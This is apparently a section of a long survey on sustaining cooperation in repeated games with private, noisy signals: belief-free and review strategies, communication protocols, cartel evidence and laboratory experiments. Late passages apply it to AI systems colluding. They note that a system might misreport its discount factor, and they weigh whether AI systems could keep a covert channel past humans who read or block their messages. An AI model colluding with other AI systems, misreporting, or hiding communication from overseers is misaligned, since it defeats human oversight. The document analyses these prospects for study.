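Mailath and Olszewski point out that no similar result can hold for independent errors, however small. Equilibria with nearly the same payoffs may exist, but the players must fit their strategies to the details of the noise. Sugaya (2011, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*) proved that such strategies exist in almost all games in which each player has enough possible signals, even if the players cannot tell each other what they saw.

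## Strategies that restore cooperation under private signals

Ordinary punishment fails when private errors are independent because a player who gets a bad signal in the first round knows it is a mistake. Cooperation is still possible in theory. Players can start with some real doubt about each other, which makes a bad signal informative. They can also arrange their punishments so that neither needs to know what the other saw, or they can judge each other over many rounds at a time instead of after each one.

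### Starting with some doubt

In the earliest solution (Sekiguchi, 1997), each player makes one secret random choice before the game begins. With a small probability it will defect in every round. Otherwise it will cooperate until it sees a bad signal, then defect permanently. Each player sets the probability so that the other is indifferent between these two plans. Sekiguchi explains that a bad first signal could then come from either an error or a partner who had already chosen to defect.

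Suppose each player independently misreads the other's action 1% of the time, and δ is 0.53. Each player then defects from the start with a probability of about 7.5%. If A cooperates in round one and gets a good signal, A believes there is a 1% chance that B will defect from then on. After a bad signal, that chance is 89%. A does better to cooperate when the chance is below 7.5% and to defect when it is above, so A now has a clear reason to act on its signal.

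The same reasoning applies later in the game. After many good signals, a single bad one raises the probability that B is defecting to about 51%, still far above 7.5%. Once A has started punishing, it won't stop after a few good signals, because B has almost certainly noticed A's defections and begun to punish too. Each player's average payoff is about 0.87.

This example uses a low discount factor because more patient players have more to lose from permanent punishment, so they stay indifferent only if their partner is more likely to be a constant defector. At δ = 0.9, each would have to defect from the start 87% of the time. Patient players get around this by splitting the game into several games that they play in rotation. With δ = 0.99 and 63 games, rounds 1, 64, 127 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 65, 128 and so on form another, and events in one game don't affect the others. Successive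 rounds of the same game are 63 rounds apart, so each game has an effective discount factor of 0.99⁶³, or about 0.53.

These strategies are called belief-based because a player's best action depends on what it believes about the other player. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extended them to every version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players can get close to the full gains from cooperation in all versions, and to any payoffs in the folk theorem in some.

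Both results require accurate signals. If players misread each other 10% of the time, A always faces about a 10% chance that B has just misread A and started punishing. That keeps A's doubt above a threshold as low as 7.5%, so A would defect even after good signals. The players could raise the threshold by defecting from the start more often, but they would lose much of what they hoped to gain.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

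In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has privately seen, so a player who read the other's entire record would still have no reason to change its plans. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, credits Piccione with first using the idea and Ely and Välimäki with a much simpler construction.

In a version for the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, each player is in either a cooperating or a punishing state and misreads the other's action with probability ε. In the cooperating state, a player cooperates and switches to punishing with probability β after a bad signal. In the punishing state, it defects and switches back with probability β after a good signal.

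Let V be A's average payoff from now on if B is in the cooperating state, and W the same if B is punishing. We want A to be indifferent between its two actions in both cases. If B is cooperating, this requires

V = (1−δ) + δ[V − εβ(V−W)] when A cooperates, and

V = 2(1−δ) + δ[V − (1−ε)β(V−W)] when A defects.

If B is punishing, it requires

W = −(1−δ) + δ[W + (1−ε)β(V−W)] when A cooperates, and

W = δ[W + εβ(V−W)] when A defects.

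Subtracting one equation from the other gives the same condition for both of B's states:

δβ(1−2ε)(V−W) = 1−δ.

Substituting this back into the equations gives

V = 1 − ε/(1−2ε), W = ε/(1−2ε) and β = (1−δ)/[δ(1−4ε)].

At ε = 0.1, V is 0.875 and W is 0.125. At δ = 0.9, β is about 0.185. If A defects while B is cooperating, the chance that B starts punishing rises from 1.9% to 16.7%. Being punished reduces A's total payoff by the equivalent of 6.75 rounds' payoff, so the extra 14.8 percentage points lower its expected payoff by exactly 1, which is what it gains by defecting. A gets 0.875 whether it cooperates forever, defects forever or mixes the two in any way. It therefore gains nothing by deviating from the strategy, and it never has to guess which state B is in.

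| Error rate (ε) | Payoff against a cooperating partner | Payoff against a punishing partner | β at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

At an error rate of 25% or more, no β works, however patient the players are.

The payoff of 0.875 equals the best that symmetric punishment could achieve with a public signal that was good 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after a defection, and for a similar reason. When B punishes A, A loses but B gains nothing overall, because B's payoff depends only on which state A is in. Each false alarm therefore reduces the players' combined payoff instead of transferring some of it from one to the other, so more accurate signals would bring them closer to 1, but greater patience would not.

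Olszewski gives an even simpler strategy, in which players remember only their latest signal. They cooperate after a good signal and defect with a fixed probability after a bad one. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, that probability is 0.69 and each player's average payoff is 0.86. This is the generous tit-for-tat of the computer tournaments, with the probability of forgiving a bad signal set so that the other player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

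*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) proved that patient players with sufficiently accurate signals can reach any payoffs in the folk theorem this way. The players' gains can be very unequal. In one of Olszewski's examples, A may defect without punishment in almost half of all rounds, so A gets nearly 1.5 and B nearly 0.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that belief-free strategies support many payoffs but do not give a folk theorem in most games besides the prisoner's dilemma, even as the noise vanishes. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's optimal actions in a given round do not depend on what has happened before. A player could therefore always choose whichever of these actions gives it the lowest payoff in the current round and still get its full equilibrium payoff. So its equilibrium payoff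 cannot be higher than what it would earn by playing this way, which in many games is well below what a folk theorem would allow.

### Judging long stretches of play

Players can make very noisy signals more accurate by pooling them over time. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) gives an example in which a player gets a good signal on 60% of days if the other cooperates and on 30% if the other defects. One day's signal is weak evidence of what the other player did. But over a year, a player that always cooperates will produce about 219 good signals, and one that always defects will produce about 110. Chance typically shifts these totals by about nine, so the two are almost impossible to confuse.

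In a review strategy, players divide the game into long phases, keep to one action in each one, and then decide whether to reward or punish the other player in the next. *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) proves a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma when signal errors are independent, without requiring the signals to meet a minimum level of accuracy.

The pass mark must be set carefully, because one that catches constant defection can miss occasional defection. Suppose signals are wrong 30% of the time, which is too often for the round-by-round strategy, and phases last 100 rounds. An honest player produces about 30 bad signals in a phase and a constant defector about 70. A pass mark of 50 separates the two almost perfectly, but a player who defected in only 20 of the rounds would still pass more than 99% of the time and keep the gains from cheating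 in those rounds.

A stricter pass mark solves this. If more than 37 bad signals count as a failure, honest players fail about 5% of the time. The punishment for failing must take away about 106 rounds' worth of payoff to make a constant defector indifferent. A punishment of that size makes even a single defection unprofitable, because each defection raises the chance of failing by about one percentage point. If the players are patient enough for discounting within a phase to be negligible, each gets a payoff of about 0.94. Longer phases bring the payoff closer to 1 but require more patience.

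As with the delayed signals described earlier, a player must also be unable to tell how its own review is going. If A learned that B had counted so few bad signals that A could no longer fail, A would defect until the end of the phase. A can't infer B's count from its own signals when errors are independent. But if errors are correlated, A can infer from a run of good signals that B has probably been getting good signals too, so A can defect with less risk of failing. Correlated errors therefore make it easier for players to start punishing together, but harder to keep a review secret.

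Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extended the folk theorem to prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, again with arbitrarily noisy signals. With more than two players, those who want to reward or punish someone have to coordinate, so they set aside some phases to communicate through their actions. Yamamoto also showed that the results hold if the errors are very slightly correlated, which matters because real signals would hardly ever be exactly independent.

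In 2006 Hörner and Olszewski used long phases to prove a folk theorem for general games, not just the prisoner's dilemma, when private signals are almost perfect. Their strategies are belief-free only at the start of each phase. Within a phase the players coordinate their actions, which lets them reach payoffs that fully belief-free strategies cannot.

### A general folk theorem

None of these results covered games in which signals were both noisy and arbitrarily correlated. Kandori called the general problem "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory" in a 2002 passage that Sugaya quotes.

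In 2022, Sugaya showed that the folk theorem holds for two players under almost every way the signals could depend on their actions, as long as each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need to communicate or share a random draw.

The published theorem is limited to two players. Sugaya's 2011 working paper states a version for any number of players and gives a sufficient number of signals, which is twice the total number of actions available to all the players. Under this condition, two players with two actions each would need eight possible signals, although the proof uses only six, and ten such players would need 40. The belief-free example above has only two signals, so players can sometimes cooperate in games that the theorem doesn't cover.

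The 2011 proof combines the earlier approaches. Each player has a generous and a harsh strategy for every phase. At the start of a phase, both strategies are optimal for the player whatever the other player has seen, so their differing histories can't cause confusion at that point. Each player can then reward or punish the other by changing how likely it is to play the generous strategy in the next phase.

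Within a phase, each player must reason about what the other has seen. The players first exchange messages about which strategies they are using, then play and watch each other for many rounds, and finally report what they saw. They communicate through their actions, so a player might send one message by cooperating for a long stretch and another by defecting. The receiver sees these actions only through noisy signals and may misread the message, and the sender cannot be sure what arrived. Much of the proof, which has 53 sections including the supplement, deals with keeping the players' incentives right when messages can be misread in this way.

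The theorem settles whether cooperative equilibria exist, but it provides neither a simple strategy nor a reason to expect that players would find such an equilibrium or stay in it. The patience it requires depends on the signals, subject to the general limit connecting patience and detectability.

### Why players might drift away

*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) examines how these strategies fare in competition with others. For example, members of a large population might meet in pairs to play the repeated game, with more successful strategies gradually spreading. Nearly all of them use the belief-free strategy worked out above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, but a few defect in every round.

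| Average payoff to | Against a belief-free player | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **A belief-free player** | 0.875 | −0.44 |
| **A constant defector** | 0.875 | 0 |

Defectors do exactly as well as everyone else against belief-free players, because the belief-free strategy makes all responses equally good. They do better than everyone else against other defectors, so they have a slight advantage however few they are. That advantage grows as they spread, until eventually everybody defects.

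Heller proved that this is a general problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only symmetric belief-free equilibrium that passes a mild test of stability is defection in every round. An equilibrium fails the test if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to a strategy that no small group can then displace. The result extends to belief-free review strategies and, with some adaptation, to Sugaya's equilibria. In Bhaskar and Obara's belief-based equilibria, players choose at the start between two plans, one of which is constant defection. Constant defection is therefore already a best reply, so these equilibria also fail the test.

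Cooperation can be stable when players' errors are closely correlated, because the players can then strictly prefer to punish after a bad signal. Heller leaves open whether any strategy could make cooperation stable when errors are independent and the players cannot communicate.

The argument assumes a population in which more successful strategies spread, which fits some groups of AI systems better than others. Developers would probably create this selection pressure if they repeatedly selected or retrained agents for their results in such games. Two systems with fixed goals would not face invasion by defectors, but neither would have a positive reason to follow the strategy, whether that meant punishing or cooperating.

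### Exact indifference

Harsanyi gave the usual defence of equilibria in which a player must choose at random, in exact proportions, between actions it values equally. In his account, small changes in a player's private circumstances make it slightly prefer one action in one round and another in the next, so its behaviour looks random to others although it always does what it prefers. Game theorists say an equilibrium can be purified if it is close to one in which players behave this way.

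Simple belief-free strategies have trouble meeting this standard. When the players respond only to their latest signal and errors are independent, A has the same prospects after a good signal as after a bad one, so small changes in A's preferences would make it defect equally often in both cases. But the strategy requires A never to defect after a good signal and to defect 69% of the time after a bad one.

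Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined the one-round-memory strategies of Ely and Välimäki in a game with perfect monitoring. They found that, for almost all distributions of small random changes to payoffs, no equilibrium with one-round memory comes close to these strategies. According to *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version*, however, players with unlimited memory can purify any equilibrium in which they always play both actions with positive probability.

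Pęski explains the general negative result described earlier in a similar way. Small payoff changes eliminate the belief-free equilibria, and requiring players to sort the past into finitely many categories rules out the fine-tuning in belief-based ones. Pęski also doubts that anyone would use strategies that depend on such small details of the past.

The players' indifference also depends on the exact discount factor. With ε = 0.1, β must be 0.185 if δ is 0.9, but 0.206 if δ is 0.89 and 0.165 if δ is 0.91. If the players use 0.185 and δ is actually 0.89, each does best by defecting in every round. If δ is actually 0.91, each does best by cooperating in every round, even after bad signals, so neither would carry out the punishments.

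*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* shows that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, only constant defection remains an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. Cooperation would require a player to be indifferent between actions at some point, and no strategy can maintain that indifference across all high discount factors. The result does not cover correlated signals, and it fails in some other games. For a hawk-dove game, where each player would rather be aggressive if the other gives way, the paper constructs an equilibrium with independent signals that works at every sufficiently high discount factor and improves on repeating a one-round equilibrium.

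Players need to know the error rate just as exactly. Suppose they choose β for an error rate of 10%, but the true rate is 12%. A player who always defects then averages 0.90, while one who always cooperates averages 0.85.

However, the gain from exploiting this mistake is only 0.05 per round. A player that ignored such small gains might keep to the strategy anyway, and cooperation would continue. The negative results assume that players respond to any advantage, however small, so they are more worrying for systems that optimise hard, or for populations in which small advantages accumulate, than for players that accept a nearly optimal strategy.

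### Could AI systems use these strategies?

Complexity is a stronger objection for people than for capable AI systems, which could calculate the probabilities, keep long records and randomise accurately. Computers can already do part of the search for suitable strategies. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2012) presents a program that checks whether a strategy with a small number of states is an equilibrium. The researchers ran it on all 5,832 strategies with at most three states in a prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect private signals. After they removed duplicates, only eleven could be equilibria over a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities.

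Only one of the eleven did better than permanent punishment. A player using it cooperates until it gets a bad signal, then defects until it has seen two bad signals in a row, and then cooperates again. Two bad signals suggest that the other player is punishing too, so both can return to cooperation at about the same time. A version that required only one bad signal was too forgiving to be an equilibrium. These strategies don't randomise, so by the argument in the previous section they depend on correlated errors.

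Besides computing a strategy, the systems need the right numbers to put into it. In the belief-free example, B must choose β to suit its own error rate and A's discount factor. A system that might be replaced at any time may not know its own discount factor, and it could have reasons to misreport it. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, B would need roughly 900 rounds in which it knew for certain what A had done, and about 90,000 to estimate it to within a tenth of a point. Since B does not usually know what A did, it would need some kind of test with known answers. The error rate might also change as soon as either system was updated.

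The systems must also settle on the same equilibrium out of many. Copies of one model might make the same choice without discussing it. Systems from different developers could rely on a well-known strategy, but the well-known strategies are too simple to include Sugaya's phases and messages, so the systems would probably have to agree on those details before the game. If the channel they used for this stayed open, they could also communicate during the game, and they might have little need for strategies designed for players who cannot.

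## Telling each other what was observed

Players who can talk can turn their private signals into something close to a public signal. After each round they all announce what they saw, and they base their later actions only on these announcements, which everyone has heard. The announcements are cheap talk, which means that sending them does not directly change anyone's payoff or commit anyone to an action.

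Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, started from Stigler's secret price cuts. A firm whose sales fall may suspect a rival, while firms whose sales held up suspect nothing. The paper proved folk theorems in which firms clear up this confusion by voluntarily reporting what they observed, which required explaining why they would report honestly. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, faced the same problem and reached a similar result by having players delay their reports.

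### Why a player might misreport

Suppose A and B each misread the other's action 10% of the time, independently. They agree that if either announces a bad signal, both will defect for a while. A defection raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%, so the punishment deters defection only if it lowers the defector's total payoff by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 rounds' worth.

Now suppose A gets a bad signal. A also loses 1.25 by announcing it, but nothing by saying the signal was good. A believes B cooperated anyway, because that was the agreement, so A does not announce the bad signal. B could therefore have defected without being punished. According to Compte, sanctions are hard to enforce partly because players are reluctant to trigger ones that hurt themselves.

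Paying A for reporting bad signals creates the opposite problem. If B owed A 1.25 after every such report, A would report a bad signal in every round. B would then have to pay whether or not it cooperated, so it would defect.

### Leaving the reporter out of it

With three players, one player's report can move payoff between the other two. Suppose C watches A, and A pays B 1.25 whenever C reports a bad signal. Likewise, A watches B, whose fines go to C, and B watches C, whose fines go to A. If a defection again gains 1, the expected fine cancels the gain, and a slightly larger fine makes defection unprofitable. No player pays or receives anything because of its own report, so nobody gains by lying. Honest players receive as much as they pay on average, so false alarms barely reduce the group's total payoff.

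Matsushima and Kandori's folk theorem uses transfers of this kind, made through future play. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) describes it as a natural extension of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem for public signals. Matsushima and Kandori's theorem requires that, for any two players, all the other players' signals together reveal a defection by either and show which one defected. If every player has two actions, those signals together must generally have at least three possible values.

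The arrangement is fragile because C gains nothing by telling the truth. If A offered C a tenth of a round's payoff to overlook a bad signal, C would gain by accepting, and A would save more than 1. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this because it rules out only gains that one player can make alone.

### Comparing reports

The other remedy is to check reports against each other. In a model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman, which Obara summarises, at least two other players see each player's action without error. If two observers' reports differ, at least one of them is lying, and both are punished.

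Noisy signals can also serve as a check if they are correlated. Suppose that when A and B both cooperate, both see a good signal 89% of the time, both see a bad one 9% of the time, and each is alone in seeing a bad one 1% of the time. If A defects, B's signal is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever A sees. After the reports, A receives a mark with these probabilities:

| | B reports good | B reports bad |
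|---|---|---|
| **A reports good** | 9% | 100% |
| **A reports bad** | 100% | 0% |

If A cooperated and tells the truth, it has a 10% chance of a mark, whichever signal it saw. If it cooperated but lies, the chance is above 90%. If it defected, the chance is at least 50% whatever it reports. A mark lowers A's future payoff but not B's, and B faces the same test with the roles reversed. If a mark lowers a player's future payoff by slightly more than 2.5 rounds' payoff, both players strictly prefer to cooperate and report honestly.

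A and B must report at the same time, though. If A reported first, B could defect and then repeat A's report, which would reduce B's chance of a mark to below 5%.

McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly strict equilibrium for repeated games with private monitoring and communication*, require strict incentives throughout the game. After every sequence of messages, a player must lose at least a fixed amount by changing its action, or by changing its message in a way that affects later play. They prove a folk theorem under this requirement. Their conditions on the signals resemble Matsushima and Kandori's but are weaker, because the test can use all players' reports, including those of the players suspected of deviating.

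The payoffs must also be such that each player already loses by changing its own action, both in its best outcome and in the outcome that holds it to its minimax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because the player is defecting in both outcomes and would lose 1 by cooperating. Because of this margin, which belief-free strategies lack, a small bribe or a slight error in estimating the discount factor need not change what anyone does.

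Sugaya notes that when two players send an unlikely pair of messages, they cannot tell which of them is more likely to have lied, but they can discourage lying if both then return to the one-round equilibrium for a long time. With a careful construction of this sort, players who can talk need only signals that identify each player's own actions, not signals that distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

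### Saving up reports

In the example with marks, each player gets a mark in a tenth of all rounds even when honest, and loses 2.5 each time. That is an average loss of 0.25 per round, which nobody else receives. Compte reduces this loss by having players store their signals for a block of rounds, announce them all together, and punish only if the block as a whole looks bad.

As with public signals that arrive late, longer blocks reduce the loss from false alarms, but each punishment must be much larger, so the players must be more patient.

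As in the review strategies described earlier, players must not learn during a block how their own review is going, so Compte assumes that signals are independent. Obara explains that if signals are correlated, a harsher punishment could still deter players who realise they are probably safe, but false alarms would then reduce payoffs too much. Even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle, because the blocks must be very long for payoffs to approach full efficiency.

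Obara solves this by designing the marks so that a player learns nothing from its own signal about its risk of getting one. This is why the table has a 9% chance of a mark when both reports are good. That chance makes A's risk 10% after either signal, so A learns nothing more about whether it will get a mark until the reports come out. Without it, A would know that its risk was only about 1% after a good signal and 10% after a bad one.

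Compte's results are stronger for three or more players than for two. With three or more, his folk theorem covers payoffs higher than those of a one-round equilibrium. For two players, he shows only that they can almost always come close to some efficient outcome.

Players can also report to a mediator, which then tells them what to do. Aoyagi (1999) proved a folk theorem for this arrangement, provided that the other players jointly monitor each player almost perfectly. Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, adds a mediator to the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The players continuously watch one noisy public signal, much like the firms in the model where Sannikov and Skrzypacz found collusion impossible.

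Rahman's mediator secretly tells each player to cooperate in most rounds and to defect in a few, and reveals its instructions only after the signal. If the mediator told A to cooperate and B to defect, a good signal moves payoff from B to A and a bad one moves it from A to B. A doesn't know which rounds will count, so it has a reason to cooperate in all of them. B gains from a bad signal, but this does no harm because B was told to defect. This version works if the signal gets no better when one player defects and gets worse when a second does. Rahman uses longer delays to extend the result to every case in which the signal depends at all on how many players cooperate.

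### When talk makes the difference

Sugaya's later theorem shows that very patient players can almost always sustain cooperation without messages. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) instead study what communication adds when the discount factor is fixed and the signals are poor.

One of their examples fits two agents that check the same yes-or-no claim in every round. An agent that does the work gets the right answer 99.5% of the time, and an agent that shirks guesses. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the agents never observe their payoffs. Each agent answers "yes" half the time whatever the other does, so its answer alone contains no information about the other's effort. Without messages, both agents shirk in every round, however patient they are.

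If the agents announce their answers simultaneously, the answers match 99% of the time when both have worked and 50% of the time when either has shirked and guessed. If they stop cooperating forever after the first mismatch and δ = 0.9, an agent that always works gets an average payoff of 0.92, and shirking once lowers this to 0.61. Lying about the answer doesn't help, because a worker that announces the opposite of what it found raises the chance of a mismatch from 1% to 99%, and a shirker's answer matches half the time whatever it announces. As accidental mismatches become rare, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation approaches 2/3, compared with 1/2 under perfect monitoring.

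Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit accounts for this because it treats all the players' signals as a single signal. The detectability of shirking is zero when either answer is considered alone and about 24 when the two are considered together.

Talk fails if the correlation is reversed. In Awaya and Krishna's second example, the players' signals match closely when both defect and are unrelated otherwise. A lone defector can then announce a random signal, and the reports will look exactly as they would have if it had cooperated, so no threat based on them can deter it.

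Their 2016 article, *On Communication and Collusion*, applied the idea to Stigler's problem with two firms. The firms' sales move together more closely when both charge the agreed price than when one undercuts the other, which can happen because customers' search costs vary randomly. If each firm's own sales are a poor enough guide to its rival's price, the firms can earn more by telling each other their sales than in any equilibrium without communication, even though neither can verify the other's report.

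### Cartels that report their sales

Members of the lysine cartel that sold too much had to compensate the others, which gave them a reason to underreport their sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, derived conditions under which firms whose prices and sales are private still report their sales truthfully and then pay each other according to the reports. They found that this equilibrium fits the practices of the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels.

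Real cartels did not rely on these incentives alone. Rahman quotes a European Commission decision describing how a member reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month and Swiss accountants audited the figures every year. According to a review that Rahman cites, trade associations or other third parties helped in at least half of the 22 major industrial cartels that the Commission ruled on from 2000 to 2005. An audited report can be verified, so these cases are weaker evidence for the theory of unverifiable messages than they first appear.

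### News that has to travel

In the models so far, everyone hears every announcement. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see only their neighbours' actions, though without error, and can message only their neighbours. Benso proves that if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected after any one player is removed, the folk theorem holds for every payoff structure that lets the players' payoffs vary separately. Benso credits Renault and Tomala with showing in 1998 that 2-connectedness is also necessary for this result.

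The simplest network that fails is a line, A–B–C. If C defects, only B sees it, and A can learn of it only from B. B may keep quiet because punishing C would lower B's own payoff, or accuse C falsely because it expects a reward for punishing. C's denial would also have to pass through B, so A cannot tell a true accusation from a false one.

Four players in a ring, A–B–C–D and back to A, can solve the problem. If C defects, B and D both see it and tell A. Suppose instead that B falsely tells its neighbours, A and C, that C defected. In Benso's protocol, every message carries a fresh random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. C knows the accusation is false, so it sends B's number to A through D. A sees that this number matches the one on B's message and ignores the accusation.

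Benso's protocol guarantees that everyone in a ring of four agents learns of a defection within 6 rounds, but the limit rises to 120 rounds in a ring of ten. If a defector gets 2 per round instead of 1 until punishment begins, deterring defection requires a δ of at least 0.91 in the smaller ring and 0.994 in the larger one.

The protocol also assumes that at most one player deviates in any round. If B and D lied together, they could cut A off from C. Benso conjectures that protecting against k simultaneous deviators would require a 2k-connected network.

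Which networks support cooperation also depends on what players can observe. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) covers games in which players observe only their own payoffs, which depend on their neighbours' actions, and can also message players who are not their neighbours. The folk theorem then holds exactly when no two players have the same neighbours. The ring of four fails this condition because A and C both have B and D as neighbours, so B and D could not tell whether A or C had defected.

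### A usable channel

All these results assume that messages arrive unaltered and on time, and that any reports the players compare are made simultaneously. One yes-or-no message per player per round would be enough for most of the examples with two or three players. But humans may be able to read, change or block messages between AI systems in a joint scheme, so any claim that the systems have a usable channel needs its own evidence. Researchers have studied covert channels between AI models, but a channel that can carry an occasional hidden message may still be too slow or unreliable for regular reports on who has kept to the agreement.

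## Experiments with people, firms and AI agents

The theory describes what players could sustain if they reasoned well and settled on the same equilibrium. Experiments show what people and AI agents do in practice, but a high rate of cooperation does not prove that the prospect of punishment causes it. Players may cooperate without noticing defections, or notice them and not respond. Even players who punish defections may be cooperating for some other reason. To show this effect, an experimenter has to compare players who can respond to a defection with similar players who cannot.

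### Cooperation as signals get noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) made this comparison in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, with 240 students at Ohio State University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.9). Each student got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and the cooperator 15. On the scale used so far, with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, a lone defector gets 1.33 and a lone cooperator −0.11, so defecting is much less tempting than in the standard example.

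After each round, both players saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the amount of random noise in this number between groups. They told players their earnings only at the end of a match, so players could not use them during the match to learn more about their partner's choices. One control group received no signal at all. Another saw each partner's choice exactly but changed partners after every round.

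| What players saw | Standard deviation of the noise | Best symmetric equilibrium payoff | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, exact signal | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Same partner, low noise | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Same partner, medium noise | 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Same partner, high noise | 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Same partner, no signal | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round, exact choices | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

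Players in the first and last rows knew exactly what their partner had done. Only those in the first row could respond to the same person in the next round, and they earned twice as much as those in the last row. Players who kept the same partner but saw nothing earned the least. A shared future evidently did little for cooperation unless players could also see and respond to each other's choices. The design shows that these responses mattered, but not whether players feared punishment or simply liked to return a favour.

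Payoffs fell steadily as noise increased, as the theory predicts, but their levels fit the theory less well. Players earned less than the theoretical maximum when the signal was clear and more than the maximum when it was poor. With high noise, no symmetric equilibrium supports any cooperation, yet players earned 0.47. This surplus is weak evidence for punishment, because people who changed partners every round did about as well.

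Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that occasional mistakes could explain both gaps. Mistakes can only lower the payoff when the best plan is to cooperate nearly all the time, but they raise it when the best plan is to defect. The payoffs also encouraged cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite two earlier experiments with changing partners, in which cooperation fell to almost nothing in one and to about 5% in the other.

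Average payoffs also changed with experience. They were almost the same in every group at first but had diverged by the third match. After that, they tended to rise where an equilibrium could support cooperation and fall where none could. By the last match, 85% of players in the first three groups opened by cooperating, compared with 41% in the others.

There is much less evidence on the effect of delayed information. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed to a shared fund and learned the exact past contributions either immediately or after a delay. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The game had a limited length, so the experiment does not cleanly test the folk theorem with delayed information.

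### Patience with bad signals

People responded to defections when they could see them. With an exact signal, players who had just cooperated cooperated again 94% of the time if their partner had also cooperated, and 43% of the time if their partner had defected.

With noisy signals, the rule that best described most groups' behaviour was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cutoff and defect otherwise, ignoring anything older. Some players reacted to the number even at the highest noise level, where in theory they had no reason to. Aoyagi and Fréchette also found that players in most groups did not allow for the effect of their own defections on the signal, which suggests that they used the number more as a shared cue to cooperate or punish than as evidence about the other player.

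Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, introduced noise by having the computer sometimes carry out the action a player had not chosen. People cooperated substantially more in the versions of the game where cooperation was an equilibrium, and in those versions cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a first defection. FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

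Leniency makes sense when a single bad outcome is often an accident. But someone who knows that a partner always overlooks the first offence can commit one without punishment. Players' strategies varied widely in all versions of the game, and Fudenberg and his co-authors took this as a sign that people had not fully learned how others played. In such a population, a lenient strategy can do well even if an expert could easily exploit it.

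Experiments on markets have found harsher behaviour. In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas had pairs of players act as firms choosing high or low output. Demand was medium 60% of the time, high 20% and low 20%. In one treatment, players knew the next period's demand and could see their rival's choices. In a second, they could see the choices but not predict demand. In a third, they could neither see the choices nor predict demand, so they had to judge their rival from a noisy price.

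Seeing the rival's choices was critical for collusion. Knowing demand in advance did not help collusion and sometimes reduced it. Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of cartels, one of the two that Rojas set out to test, may explain this, because a firm that knows demand is about to be high also knows that cheating will be most profitable then.

There was some evidence of temporary price wars after low demand, as in Green and Porter's model, but permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better. This fits poorly with the leniency in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's games and the short memories that Aoyagi and Fréchette found. The games differ in many ways, and researchers can only find the best-fitting strategy among those they test, so these results don't show that people have one typical way of punishing.

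### What people do with private signals

In theory, ordinary punishment fails when players have private signals with independent errors. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people cooperate anyway. They recruited 206 people in New York and kept expected payoffs the same across three treatments. In one, players saw each other's actions exactly. In the other two, they saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in one of these treatments, while in the other each player saw only the signal about their partner.

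The chance of another round was again 90%. On the standard scale, a lone defector got 1.36 and a lone cooperator −0.36. The table shows how often people cooperated. The first two rows cover the last four matches, when players had some experience.

| | Exact | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **In all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
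| **After cooperating and seeing a good signal** | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| **After cooperating and seeing a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **After defecting and seeing a good signal** | 22% | 47% | 35% |

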